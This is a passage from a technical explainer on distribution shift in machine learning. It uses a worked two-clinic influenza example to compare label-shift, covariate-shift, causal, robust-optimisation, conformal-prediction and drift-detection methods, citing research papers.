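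For the two clinics, this is the equation solved in the previous section. The old rule flags 8/9 of source patients with influenza, 2/11 of those without and 70% of target patients, so s is 73.3%. Influenza is then 0.733/0.45 = 1.629 times as common as in the source, and its absence 0.267/0.55 = 0.486 times as common. For patients with fever and cough, the new probability of influenza is

0.8 × 1.629 / (0.8 × 1.629 + 0.2 × 0.486) = 0.931

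For the others, it is 27%, so the old rule remains the best one, with an error of 13%.

Lipton and colleagues describe a pneumonia model that flags about 0.1% of chest X-rays for months and then flags 5% in January. They suspect the true pneumonia rate is above 5%. Suppose the model catches half of all pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 0.05% of other patients. It would then flag about 0.1% of patients when 0.1% have pneumonia. If it flags 5%, the true rate is (0.05 − 0.0005) / (0.5 − 0.0005) = 9.9%.

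This works even with an inaccurate classifier, as long as its predictions differ enough between labels for the equations to have a single solution, which is easy to check on source data. The source must also contain every label that occurs in the target. A weak classifier makes the estimate less precise. In the two-clinic example, solving for s means dividing by 8/9 − 2/11 = 0.71, and with 100 target patients the standard error of s is about 6.5 percentage points. If the classifier flagged patients with influenza only 10 points more often than the rest, the standard error would be about 46 points.

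*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) favours an older procedure that uses the model's probabilities. It averages the predicted probabilities over the target patients, takes the average as the new influenza rate, adjusts the predictions to that rate, and repeats. For the two clinics, the rate goes from 45% to 59%, 66% and 70%, and settles at 73%. (The 59% after one round is the influenza rate under covariate shift.)

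This procedure requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that, for example, 80% of the patients given an 80% probability of influenza have it. Suppose an overconfident model reported 95% and 2% where the true probabilities were 80% and 10%. If the second clinic were identical to the first, where the influenza rate is 45%, the procedure would estimate a rate of 49%. In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) prove that calibration and an invertible confusion matrix are enough for the procedure to converge on the right answer. In their experiments, its mean squared error was as little as a tenth of the confusion-matrix method's. They attribute the difference to the information lost in reducing predictions to a confusion matrix.

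None of this helps in the changed clinic, where P(X|Y) is different because the second infection causes symptoms in many patients without influenza. The true influenza rate there is 24% overall and 30% among patients with fever and cough, but the label-shift calculation gives 73% and 93%. For patients with fever and cough, the uncorrected estimate of 80% is closer to the true rate.

More source data would not correct this. In *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift*, Gogolashvili (2022) proves for a method of predicting numbers that wrong weights leave a bias however large the sample. With the right weights, the error shrinks as fast as it would without any shift, but n source cases count as only about n/W cases, where W is the largest weight. If the same held for the two clinics, 1,000 source patients would count as about 600 under label shift.

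Label shift might hold if the other infection were a label of its own, because the symptoms of influenza, of the other infection and of patients with neither could each plausibly be the same in both clinics. There would still be only one equation, however, for two unknown frequencies. Garg, Wu and colleagues prove that the label frequencies are identifiable if the feature distributions of the labels are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A single yes-or-no symptom allows at most two linearly independent distributions. A third label would require another feature, such as a rash that only the other infection causes, and source patients who had that infection.

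### Choosing between label shift and covariate shift

Label shift and covariate shift can both fit the same data perfectly yet lead to different diagnoses. To put numbers on the bell-curve example from Garg and colleagues' paper on estimating accuracy, suppose the results of a blood test follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered at 1 for patients with a disease and at −1 for patients without it. Half of the source patients have the disease. In the target, the results follow a mixture of the same two curves, but the upper curve now makes up 80% of the mixture.

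| | If label shift holds | If covariate shift holds |
|---|---|---|
| Target patients with the disease | 80% | 67% |
| Error of diagnosing everyone | 20% | 33% |
| Error of the old rule, "diagnose above 0" | 16% | 16% |
| Best cutoff | −0.69 | 0 |
| Error with the best cutoff | 11% | 16% |

Patients with results between −0.69 and 0 should get a diagnosis under label shift but not under covariate shift. The old rule, which has the same error under both, is one of the exceptions to Garg and colleagues' claim about every classifier. Their proof misses such cases because the second of its two terms has the wrong sign.

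Causal direction can be a reason to assume label shift rather than covariate shift, or the reverse. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) introduced much of this argument to machine learning. The argument assumes that the process that produces a cause is separate from the mechanism that turns it into an effect, so one can change without the other. Diseases cause symptoms, so an outbreak can raise P(Y) without affecting P(X|Y), the distribution of symptoms given the disease, which favours label shift. Where the features cause the label, P(X) can change without affecting P(Y|X), which favours covariate shift.

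The same argument implies that unlabelled data contain information about P(Y|X) only when the label causes the features. If the features cause the label, a change in P(Y|X) does not affect P(X). *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components* concludes that one can hardly correct such a change unless it has a special form, such as random flipping of labels. According to *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), a meta-analysis of published benchmarks corroborated the prediction that unlabelled data help only when the label causes the features. It used three earlier studies of learning with extra unlabelled data, not studies of changed mappings, so it is at best indirect evidence about label shift.

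We can use causal direction to determine which parts of the distribution can change separately, but not which of them did change. In the changed clinic, influenza still causes fever and cough, but the label shift assumption is false. In the unchanged clinic, the covariate shift assumption holds, even though that is also a diagnostic problem.

Many problems have some features that cause the label and others that the label causes. For example, exposure to a virus causes influenza, and influenza causes a fever. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) considers such problems. If the source and target populations differ only in the distribution of the causes, the mapping from all the features to the label stays the same. The mapping may change if something about the target population also affects the symptoms directly. The paper describes covariate shift as an untestable assumption that contains hidden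 causal assumptions, which seems right.

When the features fully determine the label, the covariate-shift and label-shift assumptions can both hold. *Dive into Deep Learning* says label-shift methods are often preferable in such cases because labels are much simpler to work with than images.

### Letting the label frequencies change differently in each group

Label shift assumes that a disease becomes more or less common by the same factor in every group. *A generalized approach to label shift* (Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2025) relaxes this assumption with a conditional probability shift model. The model lets P(Y|Z) change in any way, where Z is a chosen set of features such as age, but holds P(X|Y,Z) fixed, where X is the remaining features. For example, it assumes that patients of the same age who have the disease have the same symptoms in both populations.

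In their example, 40% of older people and 20% of younger people have a disease in the source, compared with 50% and 10% in the target. If the two groups are equally large, 30% of people have the disease in both populations, so a method that looks only for a change in the overall rate finds nothing to correct. But suppose a symptom occurs in 80% of people with the disease and 20% of those without. In the target, 50% of older people and 26% of younger people will have it, and the label-shift equation within each group gives

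Older: (0.50 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 50%

Younger: (0.26 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 10%

Multiplying the old probability of each label by P_T(y|z)/P_S(y|z) and rescaling gives the new mapping. Among people with the symptom, the probability of disease falls from 50% to 31% for younger people and rises from 73% to 80% for older people.

Separate equations become impractical when there are many groups or Z is continuous. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk instead model P(Y|Z) with logistic regression or its multi-label version. They fit the target regression by alternating between predicting the missing labels and re-estimating the coefficients.

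They tested this on MIMIC, a database of intensive-care patients, sampled so that the assumption would hold at least approximately. In the source, a disease was equally common in patients under and over 60. In the target, it had become much more common, but only in the older group. The table gives their results for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, with logistic regression as the classifier. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on patients with the disease and its accuracy on patients without it, so guessing scores 50%.

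| Disease rate in the source, both groups | Target rate, older group | No correction | Best label-shift method | SEES | Conditional probability shift model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 50.8% | 62.6% | 60.8% | 79.6% |
| 10% | 80% | 52.4% | 63.5% | 77.4% | 84.2% |
| 20% | 90% | 58.2% | 64.1% | 85.5% | 84.5% |

SEES is an earlier method for sparse joint shift, where P(Y,Z) may change and P(X|Y,Z) again stays fixed. The age mix can therefore change as well as the disease rates, as it can in one version of the conditional model. If older patients with influenza run a fever less often, for example, a clinic with more older patients will have a different P(X|Y) overall, which violates the label shift assumption even if the disease presents the same way as before within each age group.

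The gains over label shift are large, but the researchers tested large shifts that they built to suit the method. The results therefore show that the method can recover a change of this form, but not how often real changes have this form. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk leave open how to choose Z from data and how much harm a small violation of the assumption does.

### Letting the symptoms change in a known way

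P(X|Y) can also change without making recovery impossible, if the change is restricted. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) combines a change in the label frequencies with a constrained change in P(X|Y). One option is to allow only location-scale changes, which shift the features within each label by a constant or stretch them by a constant factor.

A miscalibrated thermometer is a simple example. Suppose temperatures at the first clinic cluster around 39 °C in patients with influenza and 37 °C in everyone else, and the second clinic's thermometer reads 0.4 °C too low. The unlabelled readings there will cluster around 38.6 °C and 36.6 °C. We can work out the thermometer's error from the positions of the clusters and how common influenza is from their sizes.

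This method relies on knowing that the thermometer shifts everyone's readings equally. If the readings for each label could move by any amount, and both clusters had the same shape, the patients at 38.6 °C might equally well be the ones without influenza. The method also needs features measured on a scale, because a feature with only two values, such as "has fever and cough", can't be meaningfully shifted or stretched. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components* extends this approach by searching for transformed features whose distribution within each label stays the same across populations.

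### Drawing what changed

*Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2011) gives a general way to work out which relations carry over from one population to another. It uses selection diagrams, which are causal diagrams with an extra node, S, that points to every variable whose mechanism differs between the populations. A relation with Y carries over if the variables it conditions on block every path from S to Y.

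Suppose that the first clinic swabbed its patients for the other infection, U, and the second did not. One possible diagram is

S → U

U → Y, U → X

Y → X

The clinics differ in how common the other infection (U) is. That infection makes influenza (Y) less likely, and both infections cause fever and cough (X). The clinic (S) affects X and Y only through U, so P(X,Y|U) and P(Y|X,U) are the same in both clinics.

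Let 7.5% of all source patients have had a positive swab. With the swab results from the first section, and 2.5% of patients without symptoms testing positive, fever and cough occurred in 83.3% of patients with a positive swab and 47.3% of those with a negative one. If u is the share of target patients with the other infection, then

0.833 × u + 0.473 × (1 − u) = 0.7

which gives u = 63%. Of the target patients with fever and cough, 0.833 × 0.63 / 0.7 = 75% must have the other infection, so the probability of influenza among them is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30%.

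This is the mapping in the changed clinic, recovered without any diagnoses or swabs from it. The data from the second clinic are the same 70% that gave 80% under covariate shift and 93% under label shift. The result differs because of the first clinic's swabs and someone's belief about which arrows are missing. If influenza had also become rarer for a separate reason, an arrow from S to Y would add a second unknown, and the equation would no longer have a unique solution. If the features cause the label and S points directly at the label, blocking paths does not help, because the mapping itself differs.

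It is possible to relax the assumption that only the frequency of the other infection changed, if the target clinic records a proxy for it. Suppose the other infection causes red eyes in 80% of patients who have it, that 20% of other patients have red eyes, and that these rates do not depend on the clinic, influenza, or fever and cough. If 65% of target patients with fever and cough have red eyes, the share v of them with the other infection must satisfy

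0.8 × v + 0.2 × (1 − v) = 0.65

so v is again 75%, and the probability of influenza is again 30%. This works for any change in how common the other infection is among patients with these symptoms, as long as P(Y|X,U) stays fixed. It is sensitive to errors about the proxy, though. If a new strain of the other infection caused red eyes in only 70% of cases, the same calculation would give 40%.

Even the swabs are unnecessary if a second labelled source clinic has a different amount of the other infection. Among patients with fever and cough, the share with red eyes and the share with influenza both change in proportion to v, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line. In the first clinic, 27.5% of these patients have red eyes and 80% have influenza. If the second source clinic had 50% with red eyes and 50% with influenza, the line through the two points would give 30% influenza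 at 65% red eyes. Nobody would need to identify the other infection, but they would need to be sure that it was the only cause of the difference between the clinics.

### Using a stable feature to relearn an unstable one

Sometimes a model has stable features, whose relation to the label is the same in every domain, and unstable features, whose relation to the label changes. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) use predictions from the stable features as rough labels in the target domain, and learn from them how the unstable features relate to the label there.

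Suppose both clinics ask patients whether they have been in contact with someone who had influenza. Let 75% of patients with such contact have influenza in both clinics, and 15% of the others. Contact is then the stable feature, and fever with cough the unstable one. In the changed clinic, 15% of patients report contact, so the influenza rate is

0.15 × 0.75 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 24%

Let a be the share of patients with influenza who have the symptoms, and b the share among patients without it. Suppose that 81.7% of patients with contact and 67.9% of the others have fever and cough. If contact makes no difference to the symptoms once we know whether a patient has influenza, then

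0.75 × a + 0.25 × b = 0.817

0.15 × a + 0.85 × b = 0.679

The solution is a = 87.5% and b = 64.5%, apart from rounding. The probability of influenza given the symptoms is therefore 0.24 × 0.875 / 0.7 = 30%, which is correct.

Treating everyone with contact as an influenza case would have given 17.5%, because contact is an imperfect label. Eastwood and colleagues therefore correct for the errors in their rough labels, much as label-shift methods do with a confusion matrix.

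The calculation assumes that contact and symptoms are independent once the label is known. If the other infection spread in the same households as influenza, patients with contact but without influenza would have fever and cough unusually often. If 90% of those patients had symptoms, with the overall rate still 70%, the estimate would rise from 30% to 33%, a small error. A change in how contact relates to influenza could cause a much larger error, and the unlabelled data might not reveal it.

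Relearning the unstable feature does not always change the decisions either. In the changed clinic, patients with contact have an 80% chance of influenza if they have the symptoms and a 51% chance if they don't. For patients without contact, the chances are 19% and 6%. The best rule is therefore to diagnose influenza only in patients with contact, regardless of symptoms. This rule misdiagnoses 16.5% of patients, compared with 52% for the old rule.

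### Do causal features carry over better?

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, tested the common recommendation to look for stable features among the causes of the label, which is based on the idea that a causal mechanism should be less likely to change than a correlation. On 16 prediction tasks with tabular data from areas such as health, employment and education, models that used all the available features were more accurate than models restricted to causal features, both in the original population and in the new one. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when applied to the new population.

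This is strong evidence against dropping a feature just because it isn't a cause. It doesn't contradict the theory, because the theory's guarantee is for large or even unlimited changes in the features that are not causes. Recorded causes can also be unstable when an important cause is missing from the data, so a fair test of the theory would need all the causes, which real datasets rarely contain.

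In the clinic example, if the mapping is unchanged and contact is stable, a rule that uses only contact misclassifies about 22% of target patients, compared with 17% for the old rule. If the mapping has changed, it misclassifies about 16.5%, compared with 52%. Relying on contact alone therefore makes fewer errors on average if the chance of such a change is above about 13%. Nastl and Hardt's results suggest that severe changes were rare, or mild in their effects, in the populations they compared, but they are weaker evidence about a clinic during an outbreak.

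It is also hard to know which features are stable. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed more than 82 studies and found it unclear when researchers can reliably identify unchanging mechanisms, particularly if imaging protocols, annotation practices and diseases all change at once. They add that researchers have largely not verified whether deep networks recover causes or only stable correlations. Forcing a model to ignore differences between populations may also remove differences that matter for diagnosis.

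### Knowing the change itself

When a committee redefines a label, it usually publishes the new definition. A hospital can then apply it to its old records and retrain on the results, without waiting for new patients. Let R be a patient's full record and g(R) the label under the new definition. If records with the same features are alike in both populations, then

P_T(new label = y | x) = Σ_{r: g(r)=y} P_S(r|x)

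Relabelling the patients in Abe and colleagues' comparison of sepsis definitions would correct the 97 labels on which the two definitions disagree.

Knowing how the overall frequency changed would not be enough. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) gives the example of a fair coin that comes up heads three quarters of the time after someone alters it. The alteration might turn half of all tails into heads, or it might turn every tail into heads and half of the heads into tails. Someone who saw only the two frequencies could not tell which results to change. Similarly, a hospital that knows only that sepsis cases rose by 39 cannot tell which 97 patients to relabel.

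Relabelling is possible only if the old records contain the data that the new definition uses. A hospital that did not record weight or urine output, for example, would have to guess part of the revised SOFA score. Relabelling comments under new harassment rules is harder still, because a person has to reread the old comments and interpret the rules. Relabelling also corrects only for the change in definition. If patients at the two clinics also differ in some unrecorded way, the relabelled data will still reflect the old clinic's mix of patients.

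Knowledge of how a clinic records its labels can also stand in for target labels. In the earlier example, a clinic tests only three in eight patients with fever and cough. It records influenza in 30% of all such patients if it chooses whom to test at random, but in 34% if doctors test the patients they most suspect and 90% of those tested have influenza. Someone must therefore know both the testing rate and how the clinic chooses whom to test.

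A classifier can also take the definition of the label as an input. Let D be the text of a harassment policy and X a comment. The comment's label may change whenever the policy does, but P(Y|X,D) can stay the same. A new policy can be informative by itself, unlike the name of a new clinic, because a language model may have learned from many other texts how to apply rules that were not in its training data.

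OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a user-supplied policy along with the content and reasons about whether the content violates it. When the rules change, the user edits the policy instead of training a new classifier. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate. This is unsurprising, since labelled examples also show how people resolve cases that the written rules leave open.

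Supplying current facts to a language model works similarly. In the two-clinic example, a useful document would be a bulletin reporting that 75% of local patients with fever and cough have the other infection. A warning that "another respiratory infection is circulating" would give the model some reason to lower its 80% estimate for influenza, but would not indicate whether to lower it to 60%, which would still make influenza the more likely diagnosis, or to 30%. Neither document can be written until someone notices the second infection.

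Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model applies a new definition. In the Japanese sepsis data, the old and new definitions agreed on 84.3% of patients, so a model that perfectly reproduced the old labels would still be 84.3% accurate under the new definition. A better test is accuracy on the patients where the definitions disagree, which would be zero for that model.

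## Limiting the damage when only the size of the change is known

Even when nobody knows what has changed at the second clinic, someone may know how large the change could be. For example, a doctor might be confident that the share of patients with fever and cough who have influenza there is within 50 percentage points of the first clinic's 80%. Many mappings satisfy this condition, so the right diagnosis remains unknown, but the condition limits how often the old rule can be wrong.

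### From a limit on the mapping to a limit on the error

Suppose there are two labels, and P(Y=1|x) differs between source and target by at most d(x). A classifier that predicts 1 for patients with features x is wrong with probability 1 − P(Y=1|x), and one that predicts 0 is wrong with probability P(Y=1|x). In both cases, the probability of a wrong prediction moves by exactly as much as the mapping does, so by at most d(x). Averaging over target patients gives

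|R_T(h) − Σ_x P_T(x) P_S(h is wrong | x)| ≤ Σ_x P_T(x) d(x)

The sum on the left is the reweighted estimate with unlimited data, which is 17% for the old rule. If d is 0.5 for patients with fever and cough and 0 for the others, the error in the target is at most

0.17 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.52

This is exactly the old rule's error in the changed clinic, so the same assumption cannot support a smaller upper limit. The share with influenza cannot rise above 100%, so the error is at least 3%. A cautious estimate must also count as possible errors all patients whose feature values never occur in the source.

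Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound of the same form as Zhao and colleagues' upper bound, but with a larger measure of the distance between the features. For the clinics it gives 15% + 40% + 25% = 80%. This is looser than the 52% limit because it allows for the worst effect the new patient mix could have, although unlabelled target data show the actual mix. Ben-David and colleagues expected the mappings to differ little in practice and concentrated on estimating the distance between the features.

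A limit on the change can also be enough to determine the best diagnosis. The old diagnosis is still best if d(x) is smaller than the distance between the old probability and one half. For patients with fever and cough, that distance is 30 percentage points. The table assumes that nothing changes for the other patients.

| Largest change in the share with influenza | Possible shares | Highest error of the old rule | Highest excess error |
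|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 70% to 90% | 24% | 0% |
| 30 points | 50% to 100% | 38% | 0% |
| 40 points | 40% to 100% | 45% | 14% |
| 50 points | 30% to 100% | 52% | 28% |

### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation uses a limit of this kind during training. It chooses the classifier whose largest error is lowest over a set U of distributions that the target might have:

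min_h max_{Q∈U} R_Q(h)

The protection it gives depends on what may vary within U. The table compares three sets for the old rule, using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. Each set is just large enough to include the relevant change between the first clinic and the changed one.

| What may vary | Limit | Worst error of the old rule |
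|---|---|---|
| Features only | Share with symptoms within 20 points of the source's 50% | 17% |
| Features and labels jointly | Total variation distance of at most 0.39 from the source | 54% |
| Mapping only, with the target's patient mix known | Share with influenza moves by at most 50 points among patients with symptoms | 52% |

Varying only the feature distribution does not protect against concept shift and is usually unnecessary when unlabelled target data are available. Varying the joint distribution of features and labels covers the changed clinic, but it also covers patient mixes that the unlabelled data rule out.

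A joint set may also leave the classifier unchanged. Over the joint set in the table, every rule's worst error is its source error plus 39 percentage points, up to a maximum of 100%, so the rule with the lowest source error also has the lowest worst error. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that the same rule minimizes both errors for all f-divergences, a family of distances that includes total variation. This happens because the worst case depends only on the total probability of the cases a classifier gets wrong, and the larger that probability is in the source, the larger it can become within the set. Hu and colleagues call the result too pessimistic and recommend restricting the set with assumptions about the structure of the shift.

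Restricting the set to changes in the mapping may not change the diagnosis either. If the share of patients with fever and cough who have influenza may be anywhere from 30% to 100%, never diagnosing it has a worst error of 73%, compared with 52% for the old rule. Whenever the limit is the same in both directions, the label that was more likely in the source never has the higher worst error. Tossing a coin for these patients would lower the worst error to 38%, but only because a coin is wrong half the time whatever the mapping is. A one-sided limit can change the decision. If influenza can only have become rarer among these patients, and its share may have fallen as low as 10%, diagnosing it could be wrong for 90% of them, and not diagnosing it for at most 80%.

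Robust training makes more difference when the choice is between actions with different risks. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, study rules that choose an action for each person, such as which of two counselling programmes to offer someone who is unemployed. The aim is a high average reward, for example a high chance of finding work. They assume that P(X) stays the same and that, for each x, the distribution of rewards moves by a KL divergence of at most δ. (The KL divergence is the average, under the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities.) The robust value of a policy π is

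V_δ(π) = Σ_x P(x) × [lowest average reward of action π(x) within δ of the source mapping]

If an action's rewards follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the term in brackets equals μ − σ√(2δ). In the researchers' simulation, three actions had standard deviations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so a δ of 0.1 lowers their values by 0.09, 0.22 and 0.36. The most variable action is then better than the least variable one only if its average reward in the source data is at least 0.27 higher.

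The KL divergence between two joint distributions is the sum of a term for the features and a term for the mapping. A method designed for joint shifts therefore allows for changes in the features even when a check has found none. In the simulation, with 19,500 training cases, the lowest average reward over 100 shifted test sets was 0.217 for the policy of Wang and colleagues and 0.202 for one designed for joint shifts.

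Wang and colleagues also prove that the gap between their policy's robust value and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of source cases. More source data therefore help to find the best policy for a given δ, but not to choose δ. The researchers acknowledge this as a limitation, because a small δ gives hardly any protection and a large one makes the policy too cautious.

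### Prediction sets

Instead of a single diagnosis, a model can give a set of possible diagnoses that should contain the true one with, say, 80% probability. This probability is the set's coverage. Conformal prediction constructs such sets from any model in three steps:

1. Give each held-out source case a score for how badly its true label fits the model, such as one minus the probability the model assigns to that label.
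2. Find the threshold that 80% of these scores do not exceed.
3. For a new case, include every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

The coverage is at least 80% if the new case comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Under covariate shift, a weighted version counts each held-out score according to how common its features are in the target. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes this version as practical but restricted to a known covariate shift.

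In the two-clinic example, the label "influenza" has a score of 0.2 for patients with fever and cough, and "no influenza" has a score of 0.1 for the others. After weighting, the true label has one of these scores in 83% of source cases, so the threshold is 0.2. Patients with the symptoms get the set {influenza} and the others get {no influenza}. These sets contain the true label in 83% of cases if the mapping is unchanged, but in only 48% in the changed clinic.

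The loss of 35 points is the largest possible for a change of this size. Let C(x) be the prediction set for features x. Even with perfect weights, the change in coverage is

Σ_x P_T(x) × [P_T(Y is in C(x) | x) − P_S(Y is in C(x) | x)]

For each x, the difference in brackets is at most the total variation distance between the old and new mappings, whatever the set contains. Coverage can therefore fall by at most this distance averaged over target patients, which is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for the clinics. The argument also works for more than two labels.

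Even a stronger guarantee for the source can fail under concept shift. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction (2024)* points out that prediction sets with the right coverage for each value of the features keep that coverage under any covariate shift. But 80% coverage among the first clinic's patients with fever and cough depends on what share of them have influenza, and concept shift can change that share.

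A limit on the change in the mapping does help. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2024) weights the source cases to match the target's features, then raises the required coverage to allow for the worst change within the limit. When the limit is measured in total variation, this amounts to adding it to the required coverage. If the mapping can move by at most 10 percentage points for any patient, the sets need 90% coverage in the weighted source data to guarantee 80% in the target. The threshold then rises to 0.8, and patients with fever and cough get both diagnoses. These wider sets happen to have 97% coverage in both versions of the target clinic.

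If the mapping could move by 50 points for every patient, the required coverage would be 130%, so the only safe choice would be to give everyone both diagnoses. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) is more flexible. It provides approximate coverage for every shift in a chosen class, including joint shifts in features and labels, but someone still has to choose a class that contains the real shift.

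### When to leave the decision to a person

A set that contains both diagnoses is of little use unless someone can investigate further. Patients most need further investigation when d(x) is larger than the distance between the old probability and one half, because the old diagnosis might no longer be the best one. These can include patients about whom the model is very confident, if the definition of the label is being revised.

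Suppose that a doctor's examination, including the doctor's own mistakes, costs as much as 0.3 misdiagnoses. Examining everyone with fever and cough and using the old rule for the rest costs

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.24

misdiagnoses per patient, whether or not the mapping has changed. The old rule alone costs 0.17 if the mapping is unchanged and 0.52 if it has changed as in the example. If p is the probability of that change, its average cost is 0.17 + 0.35p, so the examinations are worthwhile when p is above 20%. They are also the better choice for someone who cannot estimate p and wants to limit the worst case.

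This assumes that the doctor has information the model lacks, such as a swab result or news of an outbreak. A doctor who trained at the first clinic and knows only whether a patient has fever and cough would probably make the same mistakes as the model. Doctors may also be unable to examine 70% of patients, and if treatment is urgent, waiting for an examination could do more harm than a provisional diagnosis. But where they can examine that many, the confirmed diagnoses are also target labels, and a few dozen of them may be more informative than a guess about the limit.

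### Where the limit could come from

Knowing the mechanism behind a change can limit how large the change could be. Suppose another infection is the only possible cause. Among patients with fever and cough, those with this infection are 80 percentage points less likely than the others to have influenza. At the first clinic, 12.5% of patients with these symptoms had the infection. If all such patients at the second clinic had it, the probability of influenza would fall by 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7, from 80% to 10%. This limit holds however common the infection becomes, but it is too wide to settle the diagnosis. A narrower limit would require knowing how common the infection could become.

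It would be more convenient to predict the size of the change in the mapping from the change in the features, which can be measured without labels. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) investigated this using two large projects in which different sites repeated the same psychology experiments, covering 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. The researchers measured how much the participants' recorded characteristics differed between sites, and how much the experimental results still differed after adjusting for those characteristics. This remaining difference is the conditional shift, which corresponds here to a change in the mapping.

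The conditional shift was too large to ignore, so adjusting for the participants' characteristics was not enough. It was usually no larger than the covariate shift, but this pattern appeared only when the researchers put both on a standardised scale. They also used the covariate shift to set the width of intervals for results at a new site, and found these intervals reliable and not needlessly wide.

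One possible explanation is that sites differ in many small, unrelated ways. If these differences affect recorded and unrecorded characteristics alike, the size of the shift in the recorded ones is a clue to how much everything else has shifted. This explanation would not cover a single large cause that mainly affects the mapping, such as a second infection.

A simple version of the standardised comparison shows what could go wrong in the changed clinic. The share of patients with fever and cough is 20 percentage points higher than in the source, or 0.4 standard deviations. The influenza rate is 24%, which is 35 percentage points below the 59% that reweighting predicts. The standard deviation of the influenza label around its predicted probability is √(0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.09) = 0.35, so this gap is about one standard deviation.

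Someone who assumed that the conditional shift was no larger than the covariate shift would expect a difference of at most 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. If only patients with fever and cough were affected, at least 60% of them would still have influenza. The old rule would then remain the best one, with an error of at most 31%, but its true error is 52%.

The pattern is good evidence that a limit of this kind can work for similar sites, but the researchers could find it only because the past sites had recorded outcomes. Suppose a hospital group had measured the ratio of conditional to covariate shift at 19 earlier clinics. If a new clinic were effectively a random addition to that group, there would be a 5% chance that its ratio was the largest of the 20. But the hospital group cannot tell from the new clinic's unlabelled data whether its ratio is like the others, because those data would be the same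 whether or not the mapping had changed.

*Beyond Reweighting* limits its conclusions to natural replications and excludes studies that deliberately change whom they recruit. A change in how the label is defined is even further from the data the paper covers. In Abe and colleagues' comparison of sepsis definitions, for example, many labels changed without any covariate shift.

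## Detecting and measuring a changed mapping with target labels

Detecting a changed mapping requires labels, and a few confirmed diagnoses from the second clinic can be enough. But many alarms on deployed models ignore labels, and others use them only to calculate an error rate.

### Alarms that use only the inputs

An input-based alarm compares the features of recent cases with those of earlier ones. D3, for example, trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart and signals a change if the classifier succeeds.

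At the second clinic, 70% of patients have fever and cough, compared with 50% at the first. With 100 patients from each clinic, this difference is about three standard errors, so the alarm would probably go off. It would be just as likely to go off if the mapping were unchanged and the old rule were still the best one. If the second infection had left the share of patients with fever and cough at 50%, the alarm would not go off, even though the old rule's error rose from 15% to 40%.

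*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) limits detection without labels to changes in the features ("virtual drift") and to cases where both the features and the mapping change. Even in those cases, the alarm responds only to the change in the features.

In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no input monitor gave a reliable signal. The monitors tested 22 features at every step, so sampling noise set off some alerts before any drift had begun, and alerts did not become more common as the drift grew.

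Input-based alarms can still be very good at detecting changes in the features. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) cites a proof that detecting change without labels amounts to testing whether the data are independent of time, and that universal detectors for this exist under broad conditions. By contrast, *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) shows that no universal detector exists for drift in labelled data, and that the usual assumption that a model's loss correlates with drift is invalid.

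### Alarms that use the error rate

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) is a simple error-based alarm. It works in four steps:

1. After each labelled case, calculate the error rate so far, p, and its standard error, s = √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of cases.
2. Keep the values of p and s from the point where p + s was lowest, and call them p_min and s_min.
3. Issue a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2 s_min, and declare drift when it reaches p_min + 3 s_min.
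4. After declaring drift, retrain the model on the cases since the warning and start counting again.

Suppose DDM has followed the old rule through 1,000 patients at the first clinic, with an error rate of 15%. The standard error is 1.13 percentage points, so DDM declares drift when p + s reaches 18.4%. If the next patients come from the changed clinic, where the rule's error rate is 52%, DDM declares drift after about 65 of them on average.

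Now suppose the mapping stays the same but all new patients have fever and cough. The rule's error among them is 20%, and p + s reaches 18.4% after about 1,040 patients. DDM signals drift here too, although diagnosing influenza is still the best choice for all of them.

DDM can also miss a change that matters. Imagine a clinic where 75% of patients have fever and cough. All of those patients have influenza, and so do 60% of the rest. The old rule's error is 0.25 × 0.6 = 15%, the same as at the first clinic, so DDM detects nothing. But diagnosing every patient with influenza would now reduce the error to 10%.

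In experiments too, a rising error rate does not distinguish a changed mapping from a change in the features alone. In *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning with Concept Drift* (2022), researchers switched labels in some datasets to change the mapping, and divided up the feature space in others to change only the features. Both changes significantly reduced accuracy for almost every combination of model and dataset.

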